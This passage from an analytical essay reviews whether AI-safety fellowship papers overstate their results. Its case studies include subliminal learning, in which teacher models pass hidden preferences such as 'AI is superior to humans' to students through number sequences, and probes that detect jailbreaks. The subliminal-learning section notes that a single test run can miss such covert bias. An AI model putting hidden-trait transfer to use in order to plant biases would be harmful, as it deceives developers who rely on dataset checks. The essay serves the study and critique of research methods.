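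An appendix repeats the comparison with that rule. For cats and dolphins, transfer still fell as the rank rose. For owls and dogs, it was low at every rank, because the learning rates at which models best predicted the held-out numbers were too low to transfer the preference. A developer who tuned only for the number task would have seen little subliminal learning from the owl-loving teacher, with or without LoRA. In phantom transfer, the choice of rule made little difference.

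This check was small, with only one training run per setting. The researchers counted how often students mentioned the animal in 40 answers to two everyday prompts, one about a perfect weekend and one about how computers work. The rank comparison on number sequences was also narrow, covering one student model and four animals. It left out the Gemma students, as well as eagles and wolves, which peaked at ranks 128 and 32 in the earlier study. The correction is well supported for cats, because the researchers reproduced the original pattern and then removed it by changing only the learning rate, but it depends on much less data for the other animals.

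### Steered teachers and image generators

Full fine-tuning can also work with only 10,000 examples if the teacher's signal is stronger. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector trained to make the model say a chosen word or phrase. They added the vector at nearly every layer while the teacher generated numbers, then trained students from Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini.

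The biases covered nine animals and eight phrases, such as "AI is superior to humans". Averaged over the animals, the preference transferred to students trained with LoRA and Adam, with full fine-tuning and Adam, and with LoRA and SGD. The learning rates were 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, 0.0002 to 0.0009 for LoRA with Adam, and 0.3 to 1 for SGD. For the phrases, the researchers measured the probability of each word, because students rarely produced a whole phrase. These probabilities also rose, but stayed fairly low.

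The results show that a hidden signal can pass through numbers without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer. They are weaker evidence about the original experiment, because a trained vector is a different and more effective source of bias than a prompt. With prompted teachers, Morgulis and Hewitt found a meaningful effect in only one of their four models. They could closely recover a steered teacher's vector by training a single new vector on the numbers, but in early tests this didn't work on data from prompted teachers. Even with steered teachers, a bias could transfer strongly in one run and hardly at all in another.

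Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment for owls, cats and dogs, with one run each. Full fine-tuning again transferred the preferences, though less strongly than LoRA for owls and cats and about equally for dogs. With LoRA, transfer was about the same from rank 1 to rank 256. So the steady decline with rank isn't general either, even with well-chosen learning rates. Regularization may add little when the signal is strong enough.

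Amjith and colleagues checked this using ordinary prompted teachers and another model, Qwen3-VL 8B. They trained 12 students at each of ranks 8, 64 and 256 on 100,000 number sequences, ten times the earlier amount. The probability of answering with the teacher's trait rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and 31-fold at rank 256 (geometric means), and it rose in all 12 students at each rank. Nief and colleagues report shares of sampled answers rather than changes in probability, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

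They also fully fine-tuned two students on numbers from a cat-loving teacher and repeated their image-generator test. Given the prompt "My favorite animal", the generator drew cats 21 percentage points more often with these students than with the original model, compared with a 10-point increase with LoRA students. The test covered only one animal and one prompt, but the increase was at least as large with full fine-tuning as with LoRA.

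### When a result is an artifact

Calling an effect an artifact of LoRA implies that it wouldn't occur without LoRA. To support that claim, researchers have to test training without LoRA, using settings that suit it. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, varying factors including the prompts, the optimizer, the batch size and the randomness of the teacher's output. But they compared ranks at a single learning rate, so each change of rank also changed how well the learning rate suited the student. Testing more animals at that rate could not have separated the effect of rank from the effect of a poorly suited learning rate.

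Their measurements were sound, and two of them still matter. High ranks transfer less than moderate ones at 10,000 examples, and full fine-tuning on that much data from a prompted teacher usually transfers nothing. Their mistake was to treat the absence of an effect at one scale as evidence about what causes the effect. Blank and colleagues reasoned similarly when they called adaptive optimizers necessary, although they stated the limits of their evidence more fully.

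The title was an overclaim by the standard applied to the fellowship papers, and this was clear without later evidence. Nief and colleagues wrote that they had run only some of the possible combinations of training settings. They also could not know whether the strongest original results involved LoRA, because OpenAI had not disclosed the fine-tuning method that produced them. An accurate claim would have been "sensitive to LoRA rank at this learning rate and data size."

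Lawrence Feng posted a first version of the correction online in July 2026, a month after the claim. The correction makes the practical problem worse in one respect, because developers often use low ranks to save compute and add data to improve results, and with a prompted teacher both can strengthen a hidden preference. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and the same numbers can be harmless in one training run but not in another. Someone who checks a dataset by training a single test model on it could easily choose settings under which the model doesn't pick up the preference.

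## Whether short fellowship projects differ from other research

Several of the fellowship-linked papers had a title or abstract that went beyond what their data showed. The fellowship format may be a cause, because a newcomer with three months to produce a result and a career to start has reasons to overstate it. Showing that the format is to blame would require evidence that similar research done elsewhere has this problem less often.

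### Time, money and pressure to publish

The programmes are short, but many projects continue after them. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks. Anthropic announced its pilot as a six-month programme, but a later call for applications lists four months. MATS fellows can apply for another six to 12 months of funding, and MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. MATS also estimates that 75% of all fellows continue, which gives them nine to 15 months in total. The refusal project gained time by moving from SPAR to MATS before publication.

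Money also limits what fellows can test. *Applying to MATS* lists a computing budget of $12,000 for the 12 weeks, and Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a former fellow recalls needing far more computing than expected and wishes papers would state the total they used, including unreported early trials.

LASR Labs puts the most open pressure on its teams to publish. It calls itself "built for research output" and expects teams of three or four to take a research question to a submitted paper. In a recruitment notice, Robertson (2024) reports that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or conferences. MATS formally asks for less, and *Applying to MATS* mentions two milestones, a research plan and a poster. But MATS advertises its fellows' 150 papers and 7,400 citations. Anthropic says over 80% of the fellows in an earlier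 cohort produced papers.

The prospect of a job may put more pressure on fellows to produce striking results than the prospect of a paper does. Anthropic has hired over 35% of its past fellows full-time, so for many participants the fellowship is also a long job interview. The MATS extension probably adds less pressure, because fellows have a four-in-five chance of acceptance and hardly need a sensational result to get it.

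### What haste can explain

In three months, a fellow may test only one or two models and skip a control that would take another month. Some mentors advise newcomers to work in sprints of a week or two and drop any project that isn't going very well. This is a sensible way to learn, but it also favours lucky results. Suppose ten fellows each spend a sprint looking for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it anyway. The chance that at least one of them continues with a false result is

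1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

A longer follow-up project gives the fellow time to catch errors, if someone looks for them. Mentors who recommend sprints also warn that the most exciting results are the most likely to be wrong.

Experienced supervision should help short projects. Neel Nanda, who mentored the refusal project in its MATS phase, leads a team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 people in four years, according to 80,000 Hours. Published code also made errors easier for others to find. The reversal-curse researchers corrected their own abstract.

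The steering, refusal and reversal-curse papers each contained results that contradicted their own wording, so the overclaims don't seem to come from haste. Comparing the claims with those results would have taken an afternoon, and three more months of experiments would not have corrected the wording.

A lack of time also doesn't explain why the steering paper didn't look at questions individually, since the scores already existed. The number of models was a limitation for some projects, but not for the refusal paper.

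The reward for a striking claim is a better explanation, but researchers outside fellowships get that reward too.

### Sparse autoencoders, a claim that spread further

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) helped start one of the largest lines of research in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The paper is only partly linked to MATS. Hoagy Cunningham lists MATS as an affiliation and thanks the programme for its help, but the other four authors don't list it, and the project built on earlier work by one of them, Lee Sharkey.

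A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers c, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the entries of c),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and α sets the penalty for using features. Suppose the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions can rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can do so alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty favours that solution. Researchers hoped that the directions they found in this way would match the concepts that the model itself uses.

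Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe the text that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict its activations on other text. The features scored higher than random directions, single entries of the residual stream and two standard statistical methods, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. The activations rebuilt from the features also lost information. Substituting them for the originals in one layer of the smaller model raised its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, from 25 to 40.

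The researchers reported both weaknesses, but they still wrote in the abstract that their work indicates "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". Superposition is the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The interpretable features and incomplete reconstruction in two small models were encouraging, but they didn't show that anyone could separate a model's features in general.

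### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues published the first broad test of whether the features were useful, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained classifiers on 113 datasets, for example to recognise front-page headlines. Five ordinary methods used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and another used a small number of autoencoder features. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with the autoencoder method as an option and once without it, and compared the two picks on new data.

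When training data was plentiful and balanced, the autoencoder was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having it available slightly lowered the average score. The researchers expected it to help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but on average it made no meaningful improvement in those cases either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

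Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including requests hidden by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using about 20 autoencoder features fitted its training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

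The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It had found them helpful for spotting accidental patterns in its own datasets and didn't call them useless, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could spot such patterns too.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalize better. On this view, the experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts helps classification, not whether the autoencoder found the right concepts. Nanda replied that several failed applications and known defects had together changed his mind, and that a useful decomposition should not have performed so much worse than a simple probe.

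Marks is right about the probes that used only a few features. But Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's complete reconstruction of the activations, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations. That result doesn't depend on using only a few features, and it suggests that the autoencoder discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

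### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

A more basic test is whether the method can recover features that researchers already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

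Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore restricted part of each autoencoder to random or nearly random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained autoencoder.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
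| Targeted editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are uncomfortably close, but one of the three "random" baselines is only partly random. It lets each direction move during training until its cosine similarity to the random starting point falls to 0.8. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length can come from training, which leaves considerable room to learn. The experiment supports the researchers' stated conclusion that the usual scores aren't enough to show that a decomposition is meaningful, but it doesn't establish that fully trained autoencoders learn nothing meaningful.

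It also shows a gap in the original paper's controls. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions but did not train anything around those directions, so the random directions were easier to beat.

By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed 138 studies. It attributes part of the disagreement among them to researchers testing different things. A feature may have a clear description, support a useful classifier, or play a part in the model's computation, and evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. The results also depend on the baseline. Some positive results came from comparing autoencoder features with activations from only the last token, and the advantage shrank when other researchers used a stronger baseline that combined information from all the tokens.

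The method remains useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses, but later results have weakened the hope that it could produce a complete list of the model's concepts. Permanent teams with far more time and computing power had much the same hope as Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released autoencoders for its Gemma models.

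### A university result with a similar history

A well-known result from a university group followed a similar course. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find out what a model treats as true without any labelled answers. They trained a probe on pairs of statements, one answering a question "yes" and the other "no". If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the probe gives that each statement is true, training minimizes

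(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. A probe that tracks truth gets a perfect score of zero.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that probes tracking arbitrary features can do equally well. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 whenever a question contains the word "banana", and the reverse otherwise. It would also score zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true. When the researchers added irrelevant words to the prompts, the method often learned to detect those words instead of the intended answer.

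The weakness resembles the one in the refusal paper. In both cases, researchers found and named a direction that passed their tests, and later work showed that other directions could pass the same tests. This happened even in a university setting. Experienced researchers have also had to revise their work, as when three established researchers withdrew the "two-hop curse" title from a paper that credits no fellowship.

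One or two examples are too few to establish a normal failure rate, and published reproducibility figures measure something else. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5%. The central measurements behind the fellowship results have mostly reproduced, which compares well with that figure, but critics of those results could usually start from published code. Raff's figure also doesn't measure how often abstracts overstate results that do reproduce.

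### How long criticism took

The next table gives the time between a result's first public version and the first substantial challenge to it. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement. For sparse autoencoders, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two narrower negative results from 2024.

| Result | Preprint | Peer-reviewed version | Challenge | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | September 2023 | May 2024 | Mayne, November 2023 | 2 |
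| Steering vectors | December 2023 | August 2024 | Tan and colleagues, July 2024 | 7 |
| Refusal direction | June 2024 | December 2024 | Wollschläger and colleagues, February 2025 | 8 |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | April 2026 | Nief and colleagues, June 2026 | 11 |
| Latent knowledge (university) | December 2022 | May 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 | 12 |
| Out-of-context reasoning (*Connecting the Dots*) | June 2024 | December 2024 | Wang and colleagues, July 2025 | 13 |
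| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | May 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 17 |

The time before the university result was challenged falls within the range for the other results, so there is no sign here that fellowship results go unchallenged for longer. How quickly a result is challenged is also a poor measure of its quality, because early challenges can be wrong. The fastest challenge, to the reversal curse, contained a mistake about the published experiments, and Nief and colleagues' challenge to subliminal learning had to be corrected within a month.

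All seven papers passed peer review, so it didn't separate the sound claims from the excessive ones. Only two of the challenges came before the challenged paper's peer-reviewed version appeared.

### Which results get checked, and by whom

These results are all famous, so they are a poor sample of fellowship research. Critics focus on striking claims and may never retest a modest paper. Suppose a programme produces 100 papers, and the ten with striking claims become famous. Five of those ten overclaim, as do nine of the other 90. The overall rate of overclaiming is 14%, but someone who checks only the famous papers will find 50%.

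Fame can also bias the record in the opposite direction, because researchers build on results that work when they first try them and quietly drop those that don't. Famous results may therefore reproduce more often than obscure ones, even if their abstracts are more exaggerated. Nobody has tested a random sample of the 150 MATS papers, so the size of either bias is unknown.

Useful negative findings can also go unnoticed because they are dull. In the online discussion where Marks posted his exchange with Nanda, a participant in the 2023 MATS programme recalled testing simple ways of finding directions in a model. Linear probes classified well but often relied on accidental patterns, and their directions didn't work for steering. The difference in means worked well for both classification and steering. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the participant regretted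 not writing a separate paper about them. Cunningham was working on sparse autoencoders in MATS that year, but the participant's group didn't include them in its comparison. Researchers could have begun comparing sparse autoencoders with simple baselines more than a year before the negative results of 2025.

Fellowships have produced a good share of the later testing of these results. At least four of the studies have direct links to a fellowship programme: Wang and colleagues on out-of-context reasoning, Blank and colleagues on subliminal learning, Yamaguchi and colleagues on refusal, and Draganov and colleagues on phantom transfer.

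Some researchers who worked on the original refusal and subliminal-learning papers also helped test the results later. Nanda, a MATS mentor, co-wrote both 2025 papers on the failures of sparse autoencoders.

This helps corrections arrive quickly, because the people involved know the methods and their weak points. But it also means there are fewer independent opinions than papers. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both of those sparse-autoencoder studies and on the single-vector explanations of out-of-context reasoning and subliminal learning, so an assumption they share could affect all four. Tests from outside this group, such as the Zurich reproduction of subliminal learning, are valuable partly for that reason.

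A fair test of the fellowship format would match a random sample of programme papers with papers on the same subjects, from the same years, by researchers outside the programmes. Reviewers who didn't know which papers came from fellowships could then check each paper's abstract against its tables. This would need no new experiments, and it would include the obscure papers that critics have ignored.
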